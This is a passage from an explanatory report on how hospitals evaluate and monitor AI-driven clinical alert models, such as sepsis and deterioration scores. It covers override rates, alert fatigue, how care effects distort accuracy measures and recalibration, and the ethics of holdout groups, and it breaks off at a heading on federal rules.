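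*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports results from two children's emergency departments. When a child's score exceeds the threshold, a pop-up alerts the nurse, and clinicians then call a sepsis huddle, a brief meeting about whether to treat.

| System | First to receive the flag | What staff did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
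| TREWS | Doctor or nurse, by icon | Evaluated 89% of flagged patients, 73% within three hours | Lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse, by pop-up | Answered 94% of alerts | 9.5% of sepsis patients, against a projected 11.4% |
| Kaiser | Remote nurse | No clear change in treatment | 15.8% of flagged patients, against 20.4% without the program |
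| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Team activated in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3% | 18.6% of high-risk patients, down from 23.1% |
| Children's departments | Emergency nurse, by pop-up | Gave first fluids 17 minutes sooner | 4.7% of sepsis patients, down from 6.1% |

The five systems cannot be ranked by their death rates, because Kaiser and RWJBarnabas counted deaths among patients with high scores, while San Diego and the children's departments counted deaths among patients with sepsis, including those the model missed. The comparisons also vary greatly in strength.

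### Patients whose doctors respond quickly

The evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from comparing patients by how their clinicians responded. A 2022 study led by Roy Adams compared sepsis patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with the rest. According to Boussina and colleagues, the first group had significantly lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays.

Clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to confirm, and that alone can produce such a result. Suppose a system flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and confirming an alert has no effect on their care. In 600 of them the sepsis is obvious, and 10% die. The other 400 have several serious illnesses at once that make the sepsis hard to recognize, and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the complicated ones.

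| Patients | Promptly confirmed | Deaths | All others | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| Complicated illness | 160 | 32 | 240 | 48 |
| Total | 640 | 80 (12.5%) | 360 | 60 (16.7%) |

Mortality is a quarter lower among the promptly confirmed patients, although the alert did nothing.

Real clinicians behaved somewhat like the invented ones. In two years of TREWS data from five hospitals, they were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient was severely ill in general or lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis. They also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. But patients over 70, who are more likely to die, tended to get prompt evaluations. Researchers can adjust for age, severity scores and time of day, but not for things doctors notice at the bedside that aren't in the record.

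The antibiotic results have a related problem. Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. But a doctor who concludes that a patient has sepsis will usually both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, even if the alert played no part in the diagnosis. A fairer comparison is between patients who got any evaluation within three hours, whatever its conclusion, and those who did not, which gives a difference of 1.12 hours. That difference may still partly reflect where patients were treated, because emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to respond on time. Johns Hopkins and two of the system's developers are entitled to revenue from a license for the technology, so an independent test would be useful.

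In San Diego, patients whose nurse promised to notify a doctor got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner after arrival than patients whose nurse closed the chart without answering. Boussina and colleagues call the faster antibiotics a plausible reason for the lower mortality. But patients whose nurse chose "no infection suspected" also got antibiotics 13 hours sooner than the unanswered group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That answer is unlikely to have sped up treatment, so the unanswered patients probably differed from the others to begin with. The unanswered group was also small, at about 6% of alerts.

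### Comparing whole hospitals

Kaiser's evaluation avoided this problem by counting every patient who reached the threshold, whether or not anyone responded. The program started at 19 hospitals on different dates between August 2016 and January 2019. Researchers compared 15,487 hospitalizations at hospitals with the program to 28,462 at hospitals that did not have it yet, where they calculated afterwards which patients would have set off an alert. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the program (confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards studied.

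The raw death rate among flagged patients fell at all 19 hospitals. Some of this could reflect general improvement, because most of the patients without the program were treated earlier. The researchers adjusted for trends over time, but only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical considerations determined the order for the others. Even so, this is the strongest evidence of the five.

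Escobar and his colleagues could not explain how the program helped patients. Vital-sign checks, treatments and changes in patients' care directives hardly differed with and without it, and the data did not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert. The researchers concede that a broad change in hospital culture might account for the benefit. An overseer who tracked only process measures would have seen little sign that the program had any effect. With the kidney alerts in Nanjing, by contrast, treatment changed but patients did no better.

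San Diego had no comparison group from the same period, because both emergency departments switched on COMPOSER at the same time. The team used 705 days of earlier data to project mortality over the next 145 days. Projected mortality was 11.4% and actual mortality was 9.5%, a difference of 22 deaths. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point benefit depends on the projected rise in mortality. That projection may be right, since the launch came in December and the projection allowed for season, COVID-19 and crowding. The fall was significant only at the city's safety-net hospital.

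COMPOSER looks less effective when measured by deaths per day. The published figures imply 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before it was introduced and 0.75 after. The death rate fell because the number of patients counted as having sepsis rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Winter could have caused the increase, but the alert could have too, because it prompts staff to draw blood cultures and give antibiotics, and patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If the extra patients were mildly ill, they would have lowered the death rate even if the alert saved no one. Patients' measured severity was the same in both periods, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

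The children's departments show the same pattern more strongly. Diagnosed sepsis rose from 276 to 336 cases per 100,000 visits after the alert began. Deaths fell by 23% as a share of sepsis cases but by only 6% as a share of visits, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000. Both declines in deaths could be due to chance. Antibiotics came 10 minutes sooner on average, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Hospitals evaluating a sepsis alert should report deaths per visit as well as deaths per case, because the alert can change which patients are diagnosed with sepsis.

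### Calling the team automatically

A bedside nurse or doctor who receives an alert may be too busy to act on it, or may hesitate to call for help. Notifying the rapid response team automatically removes the need for that call, but it does not guarantee a response. At RWJBarnabas, more than six in ten high-risk stays still had no team activation after the switch to automatic notification.

The study, led by Thomas Nahass, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the alerts began. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, a reduction of slightly more than 3 deaths per 100 patients. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, so the extra calls apparently did not fill those units.

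The extra calls cannot explain the whole benefit. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 stays, and if those patients had the average risk of dying, saving all of them would have prevented fewer than 3 deaths. Some of the benefit may have come from calling the team earlier for patients who would have needed it anyway. The researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness, and Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the result to "the partnership around the algorithm". A before-and-after study can't separate these effects from improvements that would have happened regardless.

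Earlier studies of automatic notification mostly had similar results and the same weakness. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 8.1% of patients to 6.5%. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* also found fewer deaths after a hospital automated calls to its emergency team, as well as faster activation of the team.

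A randomized trial was less encouraging. Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team for some patients and withheld them for others. According to Escobar's paper, patients with alerts had shorter stays, but no fewer of them died or went to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a modest benefit, but it is the only one of these studies that assigned alerts at random.

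Stanford used the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas in a different way. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted both the nurse and the doctor, who met for a structured huddle and worked through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a threshold with patients just below it. Patients who score 64 and 66 are nearly alike, but only those who score 66 set off the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert. This comparison is far less open to selection bias than one between fast and slow responders. However, the result applies only to patients near the threshold and is weak evidence about patients who score 90.

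The study covered 9,938 patients and found that the alert reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. Escalations were cardiac arrests, transfers to intensive care and calls to the rapid response team. Stanford therefore counted a call to the team as a bad outcome that earlier attention might prevent, while RWJBarnabas counted it as the response it wanted. An overseer comparing the two programs by number of calls would first have to decide which hospital was right, but would not have this problem when comparing deaths.

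### One model, two displays

Of the trials here, only the Vanderbilt trial by Walsh and colleagues randomized how staff saw the alert. Clinicians decided to screen for suicide risk at 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with only an icon. According to The Educated Patient's *Interruptive alerts boost suicide risk screenings by over 10x, study finds*, the pop-up group's charts also had the icon, so the difference comes from the interruption.

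These correspond to override rates of 58% and 96%, for the same model and similar patients. Many clinicians in the icon group probably missed the flag rather than rejected it. A high override rate can therefore result from a display that clinicians don't notice, which a better model would not fix.

The 58% also does not mean that clinicians neglected patients in danger. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025), when the team earlier ran the model without showing anyone the flags, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts. At that rate, about 7 of the 168 patients whom clinicians decided not to screen after a pop-up would have had such thoughts. The trial could not identify them because no one independently interviewed each patient.

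The pop-ups were a light burden because the model flagged only 8% of arriving patients, so a doctor who saw a dozen patients in a day would get about one alert. AJMC (2025) quotes Walsh's comment in Vanderbilt's news release that health systems need to balance the effectiveness of interruptive alerts against their potential downsides. A clinic that used pop-ups for ten different risks could not expect a 42% response rate for each.

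### Two hospitals with an 80% override rate

The override rate counts both correct and incorrect dismissals of alerts. Suppose two hospitals use the same sepsis model, and each has 1,000 alerts, 200 of them for patients who have sepsis. That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%, about what COMPOSER had in earlier testing.

| | Hospital A: followed | Hospital A: overridden | Hospital B: followed | Hospital B: overridden |
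|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert right | 180 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Alert wrong | 20 | 780 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 80%. Hospital A's staff judge the alerts very well, dismissing only 10% of the correct ones and nearly all the false ones. Hospital B's staff dismiss 80% of the correct alerts, which is no better than choosing a fifth of all alerts at random to act on. They also act on 160 alerts for patients without sepsis, some of whom may get antibiotics they don't need.

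A manager who set a target override rate of, say, 50% could harm Hospital A. Its staff already follow 180 of the 200 correct alerts, so almost all of the 300 extra alerts they would have to follow would be false.

The override rate is informative by itself only when it is out of proportion to the PPV. If 40% of alerts were right and staff overrode 80%, they would have followed 200 alerts at most while 400 were right, so at least 200 overrides must have been mistakes. In general:

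share of all alerts wrongly overridden ≥ override rate + PPV − 1,

share of all alerts wrongly followed ≥ 1 − override rate − PPV.

With a PPV of 20% and an override rate of 80%, both minimums are zero, so the figures fit perfect judgement and Hospital B equally well.

According to the published totals for TREWS, clinicians evaluated 28,243 flagged patients and dismissed the alert for 62% of them.

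| Later classification | Alert confirmed | Alert dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
| No sepsis | 5,256 | about 15,400 |

About seven in eight dismissals were correct by this standard, so these clinicians judged the alerts far better than Hospital B's did. They still dismissed the alert for 29% of the patients who had sepsis, and nearly half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients without it.

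The count of 2,200 wrong dismissals could be too high or too low. Clinicians recorded whether a patient had sepsis at that moment, so some dismissals counted as wrong may have been correct when they were made, with sepsis developing later. The later classification also depended partly on orders showing that someone suspected an infection. If a clinician wrongly dismissed an alert and nobody ever suspected infection, the dismissal would count as correct.

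### Reasons, response times and chart samples

Asking staff why they override an alert helps hospitals distinguish problems that need different remedies. A nurse in San Diego who chooses "treatment in progress" is saying that the alert was right but late, so an earlier alert might help. One who chooses "no infection suspected" is disputing the alert itself. If that answer is common on one ward and rare elsewhere, either the ward's patients are different or its nurses respond to alerts differently, and the hospital should find out which.

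The reasons staff record for their responses may be unreliable, because a nurse who needs the chart open may click whatever closes the pop-up. The answer to more than half of San Diego's alerts was "Will notify MD immediately", which records only an intention. At Vanderbilt, reviewers found a documented assessment for only about half of the visits at which clinicians had decided to screen. San Diego's pop-up includes a secure chat with the doctor, so the hospital could check how often a message followed within a few minutes, though this would miss nurses who spoke to the doctor in person.

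Response times show delays that the overall response rate does not. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the patients TREWS flagged, but only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, the window for starting sepsis treatment under Medicare's quality measure. Very fast responses can also be a concern, since a clinician who dismisses an alert within two seconds without having opened the chart that day is probably acting by reflex. Slow responses are harder to interpret because TREWS lets doctors treat a patient before answering the alert.

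Only a chart review can distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B, but a small one is enough. In a random sample of 50 overridden alerts, a reviewer would expect to find one or two patients with sepsis at Hospital A and ten at Hospital B. If the threshold for concern were five or more, the review would flag Hospital A by chance about 1 time in 100 and miss Hospital B about 2 times in 100. At 15 minutes a chart, the review would take about 12 hours.

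The reviewers should not know which alerts staff overrode, or they may be too lenient toward colleagues who followed the model. They should judge separately whether the patient had sepsis and whether a reasonable clinician could have known it when the alert appeared, because an override that turned out badly may have been sensible at the time. Adding 50 followed alerts to the sample of overrides would show how often staff act on false alerts.

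### Too many alerts

The TREWS data contain some direct evidence of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. The researchers adjusted for the number of new patients, so general busyness does not fully explain this pattern, but a unit with many alerts may also have sicker patients who take up more time.

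Escobar's paper describes a more severe case, a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs. Excessive alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not change.

Clinicians who had recently answered a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to answer the next one on time, so fatigue doesn't depend only on how many alerts a person has handled. These clinicians may have become familiar with the tool, or they may have liked it from the start. If familiarity is the reason, a clinician who gets an alert twice a year may respond worse than one who gets alerts every week.

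Staff can also reasonably pay less attention to a source that is usually wrong. This becomes fatigue when they start to miss the correct alerts too. To detect it, a hospital would track the share of correct alerts that staff override, using the same kind of chart sample every few months. A rise in the overall override rate could instead mean that the model is producing more false alarms and staff are rightly dismissing them.

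The alert burden in San Diego was low, at 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. The Epic sepsis model produced far more. COMPOSER marks a patient as indeterminate when the patient's data differ from its training cases. Its developers say this cut false alarms by 75%, but it also means that some unusual patients with sepsis get no flag. Nurses responded consistently over the five months studied, which is encouraging, but that period is too short to show that they will keep responding for years.

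Kaiser's model generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Remote nurses, whose job is to handle these alerts, do the first review so that ward staff don't have to. Kaiser spreads the cost over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and his colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford the same arrangement.

The people who receive the alerts should help design them. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, warns that tools developed without nurses can make their work more burdensome. Goettl would include a nurse who understands the record software and another who works in triage. San Diego similarly surveyed nurses beforehand and revised the pop-up in response to their comments.

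### Too much trust

Automation bias is the opposite error, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little scrutiny. Hospitals have measured it much less than alert fatigue. Clinicians confirmed 5,256 TREWS alerts for patients later classified as not having sepsis, which may be a sign of automation bias. But some of those patients may have had a serious infection that fell short of the definition of sepsis, and a doctor might have made the same judgement without an alert. The TREWS researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of unnecessary antibiotics.

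In San Diego, nurses said they would notify a doctor after about 55% of alerts. If only about 20% of alerts were right, as in earlier testing, then at least 35% of all alerts, or roughly 80 a month, led a nurse to say they would call a doctor about a patient without sepsis. Such a call does little harm if the doctor looks at the patient and finds nothing wrong, but it does more if the doctor orders antibiotics to be safe because of the alert. Boussina and colleagues did not study what happened to patients without sepsis, so their results don't show how often either happened.

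A heavy workload may encourage both errors. The TREWS team cites earlier research showing that people rely more on automated tools as they get busier, and suggests that this is one reason emergency clinicians used the system more. Clinicians in a crowded department could therefore ignore the alerts they have no time to open and too readily accept the ones they do open, and the department's override rate might not change.

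Ward staff can also wrongly assume that a patient without an alert is safe. TREWS did not flag 1,772 of 9,805 patients with sepsis (18%), and only about half of the patients who deteriorate reach Kaiser's alert threshold. If false reassurance were harming patients without alerts, they would do worse after the program began. Kaiser looked for this among 504,889 hospitalizations that never reached the threshold. The adjusted risk of death was 3% lower with the program, with an interval from 7% lower to 2% higher, so neither false reassurance nor the attention given to flagged patients caused detectable harm. Kaiser's ward staff never see the scores, so they have little reason to treat the absence of an alert as reassuring. Hospitals that show the score to everyone would need to run the same check themselves.

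## When effective care makes an accurate model look wrong

If a rapid-response nurse at Kaiser saves a flagged patient, the records show a high risk score and a patient who survived, just as they would after a false alarm. Once flags trigger care, recorded outcomes reflect both the model's errors and the effects of that care. An overseer who attributes those outcomes to the model alone can conclude that the model is inaccurate when the patients it flagged survived because they were treated.

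### How recalibration can undo a good program

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk, and 200 of them would have the event without extra care. The hospital flags everyone with a risk of 15% or above for extra care, and this care prevents half of the events. The hospital counts 100 events, concludes that the model predicts twice as many as occur, and recalibrates it to give these patients a 10% risk.

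| Stage | Predicted risk | Flagged at 15%? | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 20% | No program yet | 200 |
| Program running | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| After recalibration | 10% | No | 200 |

The patients are now below the threshold, so their care stops and the 200 events return. At the next check the model predicts half as many events as occur, and the hospital raises the predictions again. Patients get effective care only in alternate periods, although the latest data seem to justify every recalibration.

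In a real hospital, patients' risks vary, so the update would mainly remove flags from patients just above the threshold. A patient at 40% risk would drop to 20% but keep the flag.

Repeated updates can also settle on a prediction that leads to worse care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. Updates might settle at a prediction of 30%, which would prompt milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, but the patient's risk would be three times as high as with full treatment.

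Using ranks partly protects the VA's suicide-prevention list from this problem, but refitting the model can change the ranking. Many of the records used to fit version 2.0 date from after the VA began using the old list. If outreach protected listed veterans, version 2.0 may underestimate the risk that similar veterans would face without outreach. The program's measured effects were small, so any such distortion was probably small too.

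### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model's predictions without asking why they are wrong. In their example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and adjusts it. The model is miscalibrated there because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumors differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the original model will soon work better there than the adjusted one.

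They also collect real cases, including one in which ordinary treatment may have made a model overpredict disease. The model, which covered chronic heart and metabolic disease, was built on data from 1989 to 2005. It predicted more disease than occurred in an Australian study that ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. But the Australian study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, so even a careful investigation may not rule out either explanation.

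If care prevented the other 100 events in the worked example, the hospital should leave the model alone. But the event may have become rarer for reasons unrelated to care, or a software change may have inflated the scores.

Comparing flagged with unflagged patients helps to separate these causes. If the model predicts twice as many events as occur in each group, the care that follows a flag is probably not the cause. If its predictions are accurate up to the hospital's 15% threshold and suddenly too high above it, care is the most likely explanation, because ordinary drift would not be expected to start exactly at that threshold.

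Swaminathan and colleagues concede that such investigations need expertise and good data, which many hospitals lack. A hospital may have to act before it knows the cause, for instance when false alarms are overwhelming its nurses. It can then raise the threshold temporarily, which is easier to reverse than a change to the formula.

### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that preventing events can severely distort the usual performance measures. They simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than random ranking, although the model's predictions had not changed. The simulated treatment prevented events among high scorers, so most of the remaining events were among low scorers.

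The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the invented hospital, where the model flags 130 of 1,000 patients. Suppose care prevents 20 of the 35 events those 130 patients would have had.

| | Without the program | As observed with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 130 flagged patients | 35 | 15 |
| Events among 870 other patients | 15 | 15 |
| PPV | 27% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% |

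Ansari and colleagues base their correction on a causal diagram. In words, the patient's recorded data influence the alert, the clinician's decision and the outcome. Facts that only the clinician can see may influence the decision and the outcome too. The alert affects the outcome only by changing treatment. If the diagram is right, the program doesn't affect unflagged patients, so the 15 events among them are a fair count of the cases the model missed. The hospital can then correct the other figures by adding back the prevented events:

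true PPV = observed PPV + prevented events / flagged patients,

true sensitivity = 1 − missed events / (observed events + prevented events).

With 20 prevented events, these give 27% and 70% again.

It is difficult to estimate how many events the program prevented. Ansari and colleagues multiply the number of patients treated after launch by the average effect of treatment on those patients. They do the same for the period before launch and subtract that result from the first. If the number treated rises from 50 to 150 and treatment lowers each patient's risk by 20 percentage points, the program prevents 20 events.

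The hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from a trial or from careful analysis of records. Records often make treatment look less effective than it is, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and the records may not show how sick they were. If the hospital estimated a 10-point effect instead of a 20-point one, it would add back only 10 events and put the PPV at 19%. Adding treatment to the model as another predictor doesn't solve this, because treated patients are often sicker and the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

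The correction worked well in a simulation of a million patients, but the simulation did not test the method's main weakness because the simulated clinicians based treatment only on information in the record. Ansari and colleagues argue that the error is small when treatment is scarce, as when intensive care is always full, because the model then changes who gets a bed but not how many do. This holds only if estimates of benefit from the records are wrong to the same degree for patients who would get beds without the model and those who get them with it.

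The method also handles only one prediction per patient, while sepsis models may make hundreds. And it fails if clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, because the program then affects unflagged patients too.

Monitoring a model's inputs instead of outcomes still works if care prevents every event, but it cannot show whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate. When a model scores patients repeatedly, treatment also soon changes their vital signs and test results, so the first score of each stay is safer to monitor. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a related approach for medical images, in which software rates how much confidence a radiologist should have in a model's result on each scan. The brief notes that false warnings could burden radiologists and reduce their trust in the system.

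### When a prediction leads to less care

The opposite problem arises when doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical center that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumors, who live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

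Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumors and 40 of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumors survive that long. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. An overseer who watched only the AUC would see an improvement, even though 20 more patients died within six months.

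Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simplified setting, where the model divides patients into two groups and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the treatment is helping and a rising AUC means it is doing harm. If the hospital stops treating patients with poor prospects, a rising AUC means harm. Real hospitals treat some patients in every group, so these rules can't replace a count of deaths, but they show that the AUC can rise or fall when patients benefit.

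They also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it where treatment made no difference. In practice, though, good calibration after launch doesn't prove that a program is useless. A program that averts 7 of 50 events lowers the ratio of observed to expected events only to 0.86, and chance alone could produce a ratio that low.

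Self-fulfilling predictions are also hard to correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. That group might include patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it. Similarly, if a high opioid-risk score led a doctor to stop a prescription and the patient then overdosed on street drugs, the prediction would look correct in the records.

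*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. The second idea is risky because doctors probably made these exceptions for patients with hopeful signs that were missing from the model's data. Their survival would overstate what treatment could do for other patients with poor predictions.

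### Randomizing sites and comparing patients near the threshold

Choosing at random who gets the program is the most reliable way to separate its effect from everything else. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some groups of caregivers access to the model and withhold it from others. The VA's staggered rollout of wider opioid reviews did something similar by randomizing when each center started. Sites waiting to start can also run the model silently, which shows how accurate it is when its flags have not affected anyone's care.

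This assumes that the waiting sites don't adopt the program informally and that the analysis allows for changes over time. Patients at those sites get the program later. The comparison also ends when the last site starts, so it can't show whether the program still works five years later.

A hospital that already uses its model everywhere can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as Stanford did for its deterioration alert. This works when treatment depends on whether a measurement crosses a cutoff fixed in advance, as Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025) explain in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*. The hospital doesn't have to withhold alerts from anyone, but the comparison uses only a small share of the patients. Stanford's main estimate relied on 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points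 of the threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports an estimated fall in escalations with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 percentage points fewer to 5.6 more.

Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because an alert can change the scores that follow it. Later scores may fall if treatment works, or rise if nurses check the patient more often and record worse vital signs. The patients just above the threshold may then no longer resemble those just below it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example in which a program that lowers risk by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1 point.

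That example assumes very large changes, with alerts raising later scores by half the width of the scale for half of the patients and lowering them by as much for the rest. With changes of a tenth of the scale, Hait's formulas give an error of less than 1 point in the same example. The Stanford researchers had anticipated the problem and found no sign that scores bunched at the threshold, as they might if alerts were lowering them. But upward and downward changes can cancel out and leave no such sign. Hait proposes comparing patients by their first score, before any alert could affect it. This gives the right answer if early and late treatment work equally well.

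When a hospital updates its model, a score of 65 may not mean the same thing in March as in June. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method to changing models and thresholds. The adapted method estimates the effect of qualifying for an intervention rather than receiving it, so an effective treatment would look weak if staff often failed to follow through.

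### A small group without flags

Once a program is running everywhere, neither method continues to provide outcomes for untreated high-risk patients. A hospital could still collect them by leaving a small random group, called a holdout set, unflagged. In the first example, it might withhold flags from 100 of the 1,000 patients. If about 20 of them have the event, the model's 20% estimate was right and care explains the lower rate among the rest. If about 10 do, the model was overestimating risk. A group of 100 would usually be large enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

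Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using untreated flagged patients as a substitute. Doctors may have chosen not to treat those patients because they looked well, so their outcomes would make the model seem to overestimate risk.

Refitting a model takes a larger group than checking it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size by minimizing

total harm = n × a + (N − n) × b(n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the number without scores, a is the average harm to each of them, and b(n) is the average harm to everyone else when the new model learns from n patients. A larger group improves the new model, but by less with each added patient. For a score that guides aspirin treatment to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they estimated that the best size was about 10,300 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years, or 2.6%. By their figures, going without the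 score would cause at most a few dozen extra cases in that group.

The best share to hold out generally shrinks as the population grows, which favors national systems. But even a national holdout can show only so much when events are rare. Holding out 1% of the veterans on the VA's suicide-prevention list would mean about 63 a month. At the 2018 rates, one of them would die by suicide about every two and a half years, which is far too few deaths to check the model's predictions of death. About three a month would attempt suicide or die by it, enough for a rough check within a year or two.

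The group can be temporary. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. Everyone would get a flag between tests, but a fault that began just after one test would go unnoticed until the next.

### Is it fair to withhold a flag?

In the group of 100, about 10 people would have an event that care could have prevented. If the hospital already knows that the program prevents half of all events, withholding it from these people is hard to justify.

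SPARRA gives Scottish family doctors each patient's risk of an emergency admission within a year. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) say a holdout could be acceptable for this model because the danger is rarely immediate and the score is one of many things a doctor considers. They call a holdout for Epic's sepsis model "a gross violation" of research ethics because patients are already very ill and a missed case can kill within hours.

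The second verdict assumes that the flag helps. Epic's first version missed most of the Michigan patients who needed an alert, so withholding its flags might have done patients little harm. The severity of the illness limits how much harm withholding a flag could do, but the actual harm depends on how much the flag adds to ordinary care.

Chislett and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty can justify withholding scores for long. They argue that if score-guided care is proven to work, withholding it harms patients, and if it works no better than ordinary care, there is no reason to use the model. But many programs, including the VA's suicide-prevention list, go for years without being shown either to work or to be no better than ordinary care. During that time, a patient without a flag may be no worse off, and flagging everyone is also an experiment because its effect is unknown, but it has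 no comparison group.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that omitting a holdout can be unethical, because everyone then depends on a model that nobody can update safely. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. The argument is also weaker for a hospital that only needs to measure its program's effect, since comparing patients just above and just below the threshold might do that without withholding anything.

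Limited staffing is another argument for a lottery. If a team can call 45 veterans a month and 60 have nearly the same high risk, 15 will get no call however the team chooses. A lottery among the 60 would be at least as fair as choosing by tiny differences in score, and it would create a comparison group without reducing the number of calls. One objection is that a lottery over a wide range of scores would pass over some veterans in much greater danger than those it picked. Limiting the lottery to a narrow range avoids this. Another objection is that the shortage is itself a decision, and that a useful experiment could give managers a reason not to hire more staff. Only more money for staff would answer that objection.

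Requiring consent also creates problems. Volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the results, and a patient with sepsis may be too ill to decide. Randomizing whole clinics gives everyone at a clinic the same care, but a patient's chance of being flagged then depends on where they live.

Some safeguards would reduce the harm. The hospital can withhold only the flag and leave clinicians free to provide any care they think necessary. The chart should show that no score is available, so nobody mistakes a missing flag for low risk. The hospital can keep the highest-risk patients out of the lottery, as in the VA's opioid trial. An independent committee can stop the comparison if patients without flags do clearly worse. The hospital can tell all its patients in advance that it leaves a few unflagged at random, since Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without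 consent may damage trust in the health system.

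## Who is required to watch these models

Most of the evidence on these models comes from researchers who chose to collect it. Legal requirements depend on who runs the model. The VA, as a federal agency, follows a White House rule on government AI. Several narrower rules cover models used in private hospitals, and some of these apply to the company that sells the software rather than the hospital that acts on its alerts.

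### The rule for federal agencies

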